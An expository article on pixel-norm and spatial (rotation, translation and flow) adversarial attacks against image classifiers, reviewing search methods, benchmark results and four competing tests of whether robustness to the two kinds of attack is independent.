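# Spatial and pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and whether they are independent

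## The two kinds of attack and what "orthogonal" can mean

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack deliberately changes the picture so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person would still give the right one. There are two main kinds. A pixel attack slightly raises or lowers the numbers. A spatial attack moves the content without changing its colours, for instance by turning the picture or sliding it sideways.

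Researchers have built defences against both spatial and pixel attacks, but they disagree about how the two relate. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) called the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal". Later work found that they conflict in some settings and overlap in others. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "orthogonal", which can refer to at least four different measurements.

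Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### Pixel attacks

Engstrom and colleagues call an altered image $x'$ an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label from the original $x$ and $x'$ looks similar to $x$. The second condition is hard to state precisely because nobody has a formula for what people see. Researchers usually define a set of changes that everyone agrees to call small and let the attacker pick any change in that set.

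For pixel attacks the set is a ball in some norm, that is, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. Write $\delta$ for the change, with one entry $\delta_i$ for every colour value of every pixel. The general $p$-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the attacker may use any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Three cases come up constantly:

- $\ell_1$, the sum of all the absolute changes
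- $\ell_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's standard leaderboard, sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The $\ell_1$ limit is less settled; the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) tries values from 1 to 10. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 96, so a change that is small in one norm can be large in another.

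To find a damaging $\delta$, the attacker works with the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives little weight to the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes things worse for the classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows that gradient in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. Each step is

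$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the allowed set, and $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For $\ell_\infty$ this return is simple clipping. *Auto-ART* uses 100 steps of 2/255 by default.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as

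$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produced.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change in the allowed set. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run attacks and count the images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. That matters when comparing a well-searched attack with a badly searched one. Even against pixel attacks alone, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of only 53.4% for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The best model reaches 75.3%, compared with 93.6% on unattacked images.

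### Spatial attacks

A spatial change resamples the image at moved coordinates. The procedure in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) starts with an empty output grid, computes a location in the input image for each output pixel, and takes the value at that location. It maps from output to input because, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains, mapping in the other direction might leave some output pixels without a value.

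The rotation-translation (RT) attack has three parameters for the whole image, an angle $\theta$ (no relation to the classifier's parameters) and two shifts. Measured from the centre of the picture, the point $(u,v)$ goes to $(u',v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The turn on its own has the matrix

$$R_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

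and the shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ come after it.

Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced the flow attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. It gives every pixel its own displacement, so attacking a CIFAR-10 image involves 2,048 parameters instead of the three in an RT attack. They set no hard limit on the displacements, but add a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move differently, so that the image bends smoothly. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) criticises this penalty for leaving the attack without a measurable strength, and proposes an explicit budget. Sun, Li and Lin (2021) also cap the displacements in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*. They find that flow attacks mostly exploit local sensitivity, around places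 where colours change abruptly, while RT attacks exploit global sensitivity. A result about one kind of spatial attack may therefore not hold for the other.

Even a pure movement blurs the picture slightly, because the computed location usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, giving each the weight $(1-|\Delta u|)(1-|\Delta v|)$, where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are that pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the location. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1) gets the value 0.25, a grey that the original may not contain.

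The other detail is how the program handles the border. Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners in the frame, which the program has to fill. Engstrom and colleagues fill them with black. They also tried reflecting the picture at its border, and placing it on a larger black canvas so that nothing gets cut off. On the canvas, a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy still fell below 7%, so lost content does not explain the drop. For shifts, Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, distinguish cyclic shifts, where the column that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, from realistic ones, where a new strip of the scene comes into view.

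### A black-white edge, moved by one pixel

If a CIFAR-sized picture with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, one column changes from white to black. Around the middle, each row changes from 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each value in that column changes by 1.0, which is about 32 times the limit of 8/255. The column has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 96 values change. The $\ell_2$ norm of the change is $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, about twenty times the limit of 0.5. The $\ell_1$ norm is 96, almost exactly the same as when an attack changes every value in the image by 8/255, but here the whole change is in one column.

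The shifted image therefore exceeds the pixel limit. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of $s$ pixels changes the edge column by $s$, so the edge can move only 0.03 pixels before exceeding the limit. Softer edges allow larger shifts. Moving an image also cannot reproduce every pixel attack, since a pixel attack can add grey specks to a plain black image, which stays black however it is moved.

People sometimes notice a shift of only one or two pixels. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 participants pairs of 256-by-256 crops side by side. Participants judged the pair "the same" in 93.3% of responses when the crops were identical, 80.7% when one was shifted by one pixel, and 56.0% when it was shifted by two, though they knew that there might be a shift. One pixel is a larger fraction of a CIFAR-10 picture than of these crops, and a 30° rotation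 is obvious. For the larger spatial attacks, we can defend only the claim that the correct label stays the same.

Pixel norms are not a good model of human vision either. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to strengthen a change to an image until they just noticed it. On a photograph of a cat, the median threshold was 62 steps when the change affected 288 scattered red values, and 37 when it affected 288 red values around the eyes. Under any $p$-norm, the two thresholds would be the same.

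Classifiers react to such small shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a fixed one-pixel shift fooled the networks of the time in about 30% of cases. Shifman and Weiss found that, for more recent standard models, the worst one-pixel shift changes the predicted class of roughly 6% to 15% of ImageNet pictures. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) traces part of the problem to pooling, the step in which a network summarises small blocks of neighbouring values. After a shift that is not a multiple of the block size, the blocks group different pixels together.

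### Four tests of independence

Spatial and pixel attacks may not be independent even though neither set of changes contains the other, because two quite different changes can exploit the same weakness in a classifier. The literature contains four ways to check for independence.

The *transfer* test measures whether training against one attack helps against the other. Researchers train a model on pixel attacks, for example, then measure its robust accuracy under spatial attacks and compare that with the accuracy of a model that had no such training. No difference suggests independence, a gain suggests overlap, and a loss suggests conflict. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images, which confounds the comparison, so Sun and colleagues score each model only on the images it classifies correctly before any attack.

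The *direction* test uses "orthogonal" in its literal, geometric sense. It treats each change as a vector in pixel space and computes the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|_2 \|b\|_2)$. For a spatial attack, the natural vector is the tangent image, which is the pixel change per unit of movement under a very small rotation, shift or displacement. For the black-white edge and a rightward shift, it is −1 along the edge column and zero elsewhere. A cosine of zero means a right angle, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Mądry and colleagues found angles near 90° even between the results of separate PGD runs on the same image, so an angle near 90° does not show that two attacks are independent. The measured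 angle has to be compared with what chance would produce. It may be more useful to look for a shared subspace, a set of directions along which both kinds of attack raise the loss.

To measure *shared failures*, one lists the images that each attack breaks. If the pixel attack breaks a share $a$ of the test set and the spatial attack a share $b$, then under statistical independence the share broken by both is $ab$. The overlap can also be inferred from the success rate of a union attack, in which the attacker uses whichever of the two works better on each image. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, the union attack would break 70% of images under independence, but only 50% if the spatial attack broke every image that the pixel attack did.

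The *combination* test lets the attacker move the image and then perturb its pixels as well. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) defines the allowed set as the pixel ball around every permitted rotation and shift of the image. The attacker can always leave one part at zero, so a well-searched combined attack does at least as much damage as the union attack, and the test is informative about how much more it does. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies a weaker mixture in which the attacker splits a single budget, for example using half the permitted noise with half the permitted movement, so figures from the two designs are not comparable.

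Authors seldom say which test they mean by "orthogonal". Engstrom and colleagues base "largely orthogonal" on transfer and combination, but they also call two of their defences orthogonal, meaning that both can be used at once. Tramèr and Boneh introduce $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation-translations as "orthogonal perturbation types". They then prove, for a simple statistical model, that robustness to one nearly rules out robustness to the other, which counts as conflict under the transfer test.

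A made-up example shows how much the tests can disagree. Suppose a classifier uses two features of a picture, $p$ and $q$, and answers "cat" when $p + q$ is above zero. We test it on ten pictures of cats in which $p$ and $q$ are equal, with sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.0. The pixel attack can lower $p$ by 1, and the spatial attack can lower $q$ by 1. Training against the pixel attack makes the classifier ignore $p$ and count $q$ twice. Since $p$ and $q$ are equal in every clean picture, its scores on those pictures stay the same.

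| Test | Result in the invented case | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The two changes are at right angles | Independence |
| Shared failures | Each attack alone breaks the same four pictures | Complete overlap |
| Combination | Both together break eight pictures, 4 + 4 | Independence, if additive damage is the standard |
| Transfer | After training against the pixel attack, the spatial attack breaks eight pictures instead of four | Conflict |

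Real classifiers can split in a similar way. Rowe and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model against the union attack. It classified 84.7% of clean images correctly, 54.8% under PGD, 77.4% under the RT attack and 53.7% under the union of the two. The RT attack lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and about 6 of those points came from images that PGD also broke, so the two attacks overlapped heavily. If the two drops in accuracy simply added, the model would score about 47% under the combined attack, but it scored 20.4%.

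## How spatial attacks are found

An attacker who may rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by a few pixels still has to find a rotation and shift that fool the classifier. PGD is good at finding pixel attacks, but for spatial attacks it works in some settings and fails badly in others. The accuracy that researchers report under spatial attacks therefore depends heavily on how they searched.

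Engstrom and colleagues credit the first observation that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*. Fawzi and Frossard set no limit on the movement and looked for the smallest one that changes the classifier's answer. "Smallest" needs a common measure for degrees and pixels, so they add up how much the picture $I$ changes along the way from the original to the moved version:

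$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \Big\|_2 \, dt$$

Here $\gamma$ is a path of gradually increasing movement. The whole path is used because the $\ell_2$ distance between the first and last pictures stops increasing once a shape has entirely left its old position. Their program searches a grid of possible movements, in steps of half a pixel, 9° and 0.1 in scale, working outwards from the unmoved picture until the label changes. With a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, a person could hardly tell the moved picture from the original for images of average robustness or less. That network was weak by later standards (it got 22.7% of unmoved images wrong), and the computation the method needs grows exponentially with the number of movement parameters.

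### Three searches over one angle and two shifts

Engstrom and colleagues fixed the limits in advance and looked for the movement with the highest loss inside them:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} \; L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\, y\big)$$

$T$ is the program that moves and resamples the picture. They tried three ways of solving this.

The gradient search carries PGD over to movements. By the chain rule, the effect of a slightly larger angle on the loss is

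$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \theta}$$

where $x'_i$ is the $i$-th value of the moved picture. The factor $\partial L/\partial x'_i$ is the pixel gradient that PGD already uses. The factor $\partial x'_i/\partial\theta$ describes how that value changes as the picture turns, and a program can compute it because the bilinear weights change continuously with the sampling location. The search starts from a random movement and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range.

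The grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, for a total of 775 per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets all 775 versions right. On CIFAR-10, the values are evenly spaced, with angles 2° apart and shifts 1.5 pixels apart.

The worst-of-$k$ search draws $k$ random movements and keeps the most damaging one, with $k = 10$ in the main comparison. Like the grid search, it needs only the classifier's outputs, while the gradient search also needs the parameters.

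For models with standard training, accuracy came out as follows. The row for a single random movement comes from the same study.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random movement | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random movements | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid, 775 movements | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

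On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as one random movement. The gradient search starts from a random movement, so the steps themselves seem to have added almost nothing there. On MNIST the steps helped, but ten random tries still worked better.

The gap in success between ten random tries and a grid search depends on how rare the damaging movements are. If a share $p$ of all movements fools the classifier on some image, $k$ random tries find at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten tries, that is 89% for $p = 20\%$ but only about 10% for $p = 1\%$. Even at $p = 1\%$, a grid of 775 points would contain about eight damaging movements. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had few damaging movements, but a sizeable minority were misclassified at a fifth or more of the grid points.

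Combining rotations and shifts lowers accuracy much more than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, grid search left 66.2% accuracy with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. Shifts lower accuracy less than rotations partly because the standard CIFAR-10 training recipe crops images at random, which already exposes the model to small shifts. Without those crops, accuracy under shifts alone fell to 46.1%.

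Even grid search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the shifts run up to 24 pixels each way, so testing five values per axis leaves gaps of 12 pixels. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift can change the predicted class, so a finer grid would probably find more failures.

### A loss surface with many poor peaks

To see why the gradient search did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and a left-right shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the label. A search that only goes uphill stops at whichever peak is nearest. Suppose the loss rises to a harmless peak at 5°, falls, and reaches a damaging peak only at 21°. A search that starts at 3° will stop at 5° and miss the damaging peak. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful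 direction. On ImageNet, the angles at which a single image fooled the classifier often formed several separate ranges, with safe angles in between.

Pixel attacks have local peaks too, but Mądry and colleagues found that separate PGD runs end at similar loss values, so it matters little which peak the attacker reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that spatial attacks differ because they have so few parameters, though they did not test this explanation separately. It is plausible because an attacker with thousands of directions available can usually find one that increases the loss, while an attacker with only three may not.

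Gradients are not useless for rotations and shifts. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, introduced ManiFool, which searches for a small fooling movement step by step. At each step it takes the classifier's pixel gradient $\nabla f$ and converts it into the combination of allowed movements that best matches it:

$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla f$$

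The columns of $J$ are the tangent images, one for each parameter. ManiFool applies the resulting movement and repeats from the new picture until the label changes. It adjusts its step size and uses momentum, which helps it get past small bumps. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the rotations and shifts it found had an average path length of 1.40 (relative to the norm of the image), compared with 1.33 for the Manitest grid. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 23.9 for Manitest.

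On MNIST, a careful gradient method came within about 5% of a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool gets close to an exhaustive search in general. The MNIST comparison does not resolve that doubt, because the surfaces for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are rougher, and because an average over images can hide a few on which the search did very badly. Sun and colleagues report a smoother surface when they optimise a flow and an affine movement together.

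### Cropping and borders

Cropping explains little of the damage. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested models on pictures with a wide black margin, and the grid search still lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet model did worse with the margin than without it, the opposite of what we would expect if cropping caused the damage. Cropping may explain some of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under shifts alone was 83.4% with the margin and 66.2% without. Accuracy under rotations alone was 12.4% even with the margin. The models with and without the margin were trained separately, so small differences between them mean little.

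Replacing the black corners with a reflection of the picture did not rescue the standard CIFAR-10 model either. The grid brought it down to 5.4% with reflection and 8.1% with black corners. (The main comparison has 2.8% for black corners, so the two experiments do not match exactly.)

How the border is filled matters more for defended models. Engstrom and colleagues trained one model on randomly moved pictures with black corners. It kept 59.9% accuracy when the attack also left black corners, but only 40.6% when the attack filled them by reflection. A model trained with reflection kept 54.0% accuracy when the attack also used reflection, but only 41.5% when it left black corners. Part of these models' robustness to movement therefore depends on the attack filling the border the same way as in training.

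### Flow attacks

Write $f_p = (\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ for the displacement that a flow attack gives pixel $p$. Xiao and colleagues choose a wrong class $t$ and look for the flow that minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} g_i(x_f) - g_t(x_f),\; 0\Big) \;+\; \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \|f_p - f_q\|_2$$

where $x_f$ is the warped picture, $g_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The term with the scores stays positive until class $t$ has the highest score and is zero from then on. The sum over neighbours is the smoothness penalty, and $\tau = 0.05$ sets its weight. They solve the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate how the surface curves.

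The attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against two CIFAR-10 models and on more than 99.9% against three MNIST models. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of photographs for two seconds and asked whether the original or the warped one looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

The penalty compares how neighbouring pixels move, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts by any distance. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, likewise assign a pure translation a smoothness value of zero. Xiao and colleagues also set no hard limit on the flow, so their success rates are hard to compare with robust accuracy, which refers to a fixed set of allowed changes.

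*Joint Adversarial Training* instead caps the length of every displacement at 1% of the image size, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Its search works much like PGD. Each step computes the loss gradient for every displacement, rescales these gradients to equal length, moves each displacement by 0.15 pixels along its gradient and shortens any that now exceed the cap. It then applies the total displacement so far to the original image, because repeatedly resampling a warped image would blur it. Twenty steps reduced a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. Gradients therefore work very well here, with displacements about a tenth as long as the largest shifts in the RT attack.

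The attack ADef reaches a similar result by another route. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, start from the score gap $F$, the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct one, which is negative as long as the classifier is right. They approximate $F$ by a straight line and solve for a small flow that would bring it to zero:

$$f_p = -\frac{F(x)}{\sum_q \|D_q\|^2}\, D_p, \qquad D_p = \nabla F(x)_p \cdot \nabla x_p$$

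Here $\nabla F(x)_p$ measures how sensitive the score gap is to the colour of pixel $p$, and $\nabla x_p$ measures how quickly the colour changes around $p$. If the label has not changed after this warp, the program repeats the calculation from the warped picture. Flow attacks concentrate their displacements on edges because in a plain patch of sky, for example, $\nabla x_p$ is zero and moving a pixel changes nothing. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their flows.

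Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than three pixels. Their attack, ADef, succeeded on 98.9% and 99.8% of correctly classified ImageNet pictures for two standard models. The largest displacement in a picture averaged about 0.6 pixels. The largest change to any colour value averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 25 times the 2/255 limit on colour changes that was common for ImageNet at the time.

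Requiring smoother flows makes the attack harder. When Alaifari and colleagues went from no smoothing to a smoothing filter with a standard deviation of eight pixels, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 67.5%, and the successful flows had to move pixels about twice as far. They caution that a three-pixel cap on movement may be too strict for very smooth flows, which can move pixels further without looking wrong.

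Ruoss and colleagues limit both how far any pixel moves and how much neighbouring displacements differ. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) also limits the displacement, but searches for a single flow that fools the classifier on many pictures. *STBA* (2024) lists further variants, including one that warps a neural network's internal representation of the picture and so is a spatial attack only in a loose sense.

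### Three, 2,048 and 3,072 parameters

On a 32 by 32 colour picture, an RT attack has 3 parameters. A flow attack has $2 \times 32 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ parameters, two for each pixel, because a pixel's three colour channels share the same displacement. A pixel attack has $3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3{,}072$ parameters.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. With standard training, three parameters are enough to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy below 3%. But the number does determine which searches are feasible. A grid search over three parameters takes little compute, while trying even two values for each parameter of a flow would give $2^{2048}$ combinations. Flow attacks therefore need gradients, and searching with gradients works.

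Mathematically, every rotation and shift is a flow whose displacements follow a strict pattern. But under the limits researchers actually use, the RT attack is not a special case of the flow attack. A 30° rotation moves the corner pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 11 pixels, far beyond a cap of 0.3. The flow attack can also make changes that the RT attack can't, such as bending one edge while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

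### How a weak search distorts a comparison

When an attack fails on an image, either no damaging change exists or the search missed it, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. How much a search misses depends on the type of attack. PGD is close to the best available search for pixel attacks but can be nearly worthless for RT attacks. If both attacks used gradient steps on a standard CIFAR-10 model, PGD would reduce accuracy to about zero and the RT attack would reduce it to 62.7%, so rotations would look like a minor problem even though a grid search reduces accuracy to 2.8%.

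A weak search can also reverse the ranking of two models. On MNIST, a standard model had 79.8% accuracy under the gradient search and a pixel-trained model had 81.2%, but under the grid search their accuracies were 26.0% and 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained model ranked lower under the gradient search and higher under the grid search. A transfer test using the gradient search would therefore have been wrong on both datasets about whether pixel training helps or hurts spatial robustness.

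A weak search can also distort the test of shared failures. It tends to find the images that are misclassified after many of the movements and miss those that are misclassified after only a few. If the easily fooled images are also the ones on which the pixel attack succeeds, which seems likely, the overlap will look larger than it is. A thorough search for the combined attack takes a lot of computation. Running 20-step PGD at each of the 775 grid points would take 15,500 gradient steps per image. Researchers therefore have good reason to run a smaller search, and a combined attack may look weaker only because its search was less thorough.

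Certification proves that no allowed change fools the classifier. Ruoss and colleagues certify images against flows by computing the range of values each pixel could take under any allowed displacement, then working out which outputs the network could produce from those ranges. If every possible output has the correct label, no allowed flow can fool the classifier on that image. The share of images certified this way is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share still classified correctly under an attack is an upper bound.

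Lower bounds can also be misleading. For one MNIST network and displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, a fast method certified 6% of 100 test images, while a slower, more exact method certified 89%. This technique cannot handle large rotations, for which Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised certificates. They did not attempt ImageNet, where standard networks are not provably robust and adversarially trained networks have very low certified accuracy.

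## The case that the two are independent

Engstrom and colleagues base their claim of independence on two experiments. In one, models trained against pixel attacks were no better at resisting rotations and shifts. In the other, pixel and spatial attacks did roughly additive damage when used together.

The first result is plausible because of how adversarial training works. Pixel training lowers the loss on pictures inside the pixel ball, and scaled, rotated or shifted pictures nearly always lie outside it. Rowe and colleagues applied these transformations to every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured the change in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. None of the transformed pictures fell within the usual pixel limits. Robustness inside the ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to rotated pictures, though it may still carry over to them.

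### What pixel training does for rotations and shifts

For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, similar to the networks of Mądry and colleagues. They attacked each network with the 775-point grid of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels, and also with shifts alone and rotations alone.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, pixel-trained | Survivors, standard | Survivors, pixel-trained |
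|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.3% | 98.7% | | |
| MNIST | Shifts | 89.8% | 34.1% | 90% | 35% |
| MNIST | Rotations | 71.0% | 72.0% | 71% | 73% |
| MNIST | Both | 26.0% | 1.2% | 26% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.6% | 80.2% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifts | 66.2% | 59.0% | 71% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations | 24.7% | 21.0% | 27% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 2.8% | 6.0% | 3% | 8% |

"Survivors" is the share of images classified correctly without an attack that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives this share exactly, because the grid includes the unmoved image.

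The CIFAR-10 results for shifts alone and rotations alone are the study's best evidence for independence. The pixel-trained model has lower accuracy under both attacks, but its accuracy on clean images is also 12 points lower. Of the images each model classifies correctly without an attack, almost the same share remain correct under attack (71% and 74% for shifts, 27% and 26% for rotations). We would expect this if pixel training had no effect on spatial robustness.

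Engstrom and colleagues also trained models on the worst of ten random movements of each picture. Accuracy under the full grid rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on MNIST, and clean accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the standard model's. Networks of the same kind can therefore learn to resist movement, so the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model's poor score does not mean that the task is impossible for them.

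Training against spatial attacks does not seem to help against pixel attacks either. Rowe and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 models against the RT attack with different settings. Both kept about 82% accuracy under that attack, and both scored 0.0% under PGD with a limit of about 8/255. A standard model also scored 0.0%, so spatial training gave no measurable benefit, but the test could not have detected harm because accuracy could not fall any lower. Spatial training might still help against much weaker pixel attacks, since the test used only one limit.

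### What "additive" rests on

To test the combined attack, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the accuracy of several classifiers against the pixel limit $\varepsilon$. They compared PGD alone, PGD with a random rotation and shift, and PGD with the rotation and shift that a grid search found most damaging in combination with it. They describe the combined damage as "(approximately) additive" based on the curves, but give no formula or measure of fit.

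Write $A_0$ for clean accuracy, $A_P$ for accuracy under the pixel attack and $A_S$ for accuracy under the spatial attack. If the two losses simply add, accuracy under the combined attack is

$$A_{PS} = A_0 - (A_0 - A_P) - (A_0 - A_S) = A_P + A_S - A_0$$

If the effects of the two attacks add, a model with 90% clean accuracy that falls to 60% under either attack alone would fall to 30% under both. If the spatial attack already did everything a pixel attack could do, the combined attack would leave accuracy at 60%. The additive pattern is therefore good evidence that neither attack makes the other redundant.

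Additive losses are weaker evidence that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. If every image had a safety margin, each attack used up one unit of it, and the margins were spread evenly between zero and four units, either attack alone would break the quarter of the images with the smallest margins, and both together would break half. The losses would add exactly, even though both attacks reduce the same margin and break the same images when used alone. If most margins were instead between one and two units, the two attacks together would break far more images than the sum of what each breaks alone. How the losses combine therefore depends partly on how the margins are distributed, which has nothing to do with whether the attacks are related.

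Additive damage also differs from statistical independence. If surviving one attack gave no information about surviving the other, and the combined attack broke only images that one of them breaks alone, accuracy under the combined attack would be $A_P A_S / A_0$. In the example this is 40%, whereas additive damage gives 30%. A rough description of the curves does not provide the numbers needed to tell the two apart.

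The grid search also leaves little accuracy for a pixel attack to remove. The pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model has 6.0% accuracy under the grid search, so the additive formula predicts zero accuracy once the pixel attack removes six points. Beyond that, additive and more-than-additive damage look the same. Random movements leave the same model with 58.3% accuracy, so they allow a much better test. On CIFAR-10, the support for additivity probably comes mainly from random movements or from models trained to resist movement.

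### A missing gain and a missing effect

Engstrom and colleagues write that models trained against pixel attacks "do not achieve higher robustness to spatial perturbations", and take this as evidence that the two kinds of attack are orthogonal. But ruling out a gain in spatial robustness doesn't establish independence, because there could still be a loss, which the transfer test counts as conflict.

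On MNIST, the more pixel-robust model is less robust to spatial attacks. Its accuracy under the full grid is about 25 points lower, while clean accuracy differs by only 0.7 points, so the gap cannot be explained by a generally worse classifier. Nearly all of the harm comes from shifts, since accuracy is 56 points lower under shifts alone but one point higher under rotations alone. The gap also appears without an exhaustive search. Accuracy falls from 73.3% to 51.2% under the worst of ten random movements, and from 98.6% to 93.7% under a single random shift. Tramèr and Boneh cite the same study as a case where more pixel robustness meant less spatial robustness, and I think that is the better reading of the MNIST result.

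The CIFAR-10 score under the full grid instead rises with pixel training, from 2.8% to 6.0%, but this gain is unreliable. When Engstrom and colleagues compared ways of filling the empty corners, the pixel-trained model scored 7.2% with black corners, against 8.1% for the standard model, and 12.9% with reflection, against 5.4%. The standard model appears to be the same one as in the main comparison, yet its two scores with black corners, 2.8% and 8.1%, differ by more than the supposed gain.

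Scores this low also make changes in either direction hard to detect. A standard model that scores 2.8% can lose at most 2.8 points, so the full grid could hardly have shown harm from pixel training on CIFAR-10. An improvement could also go unnoticed, because the score would stay the same if pixel training cut the share of damaging movements for some image from 40% to 5%.

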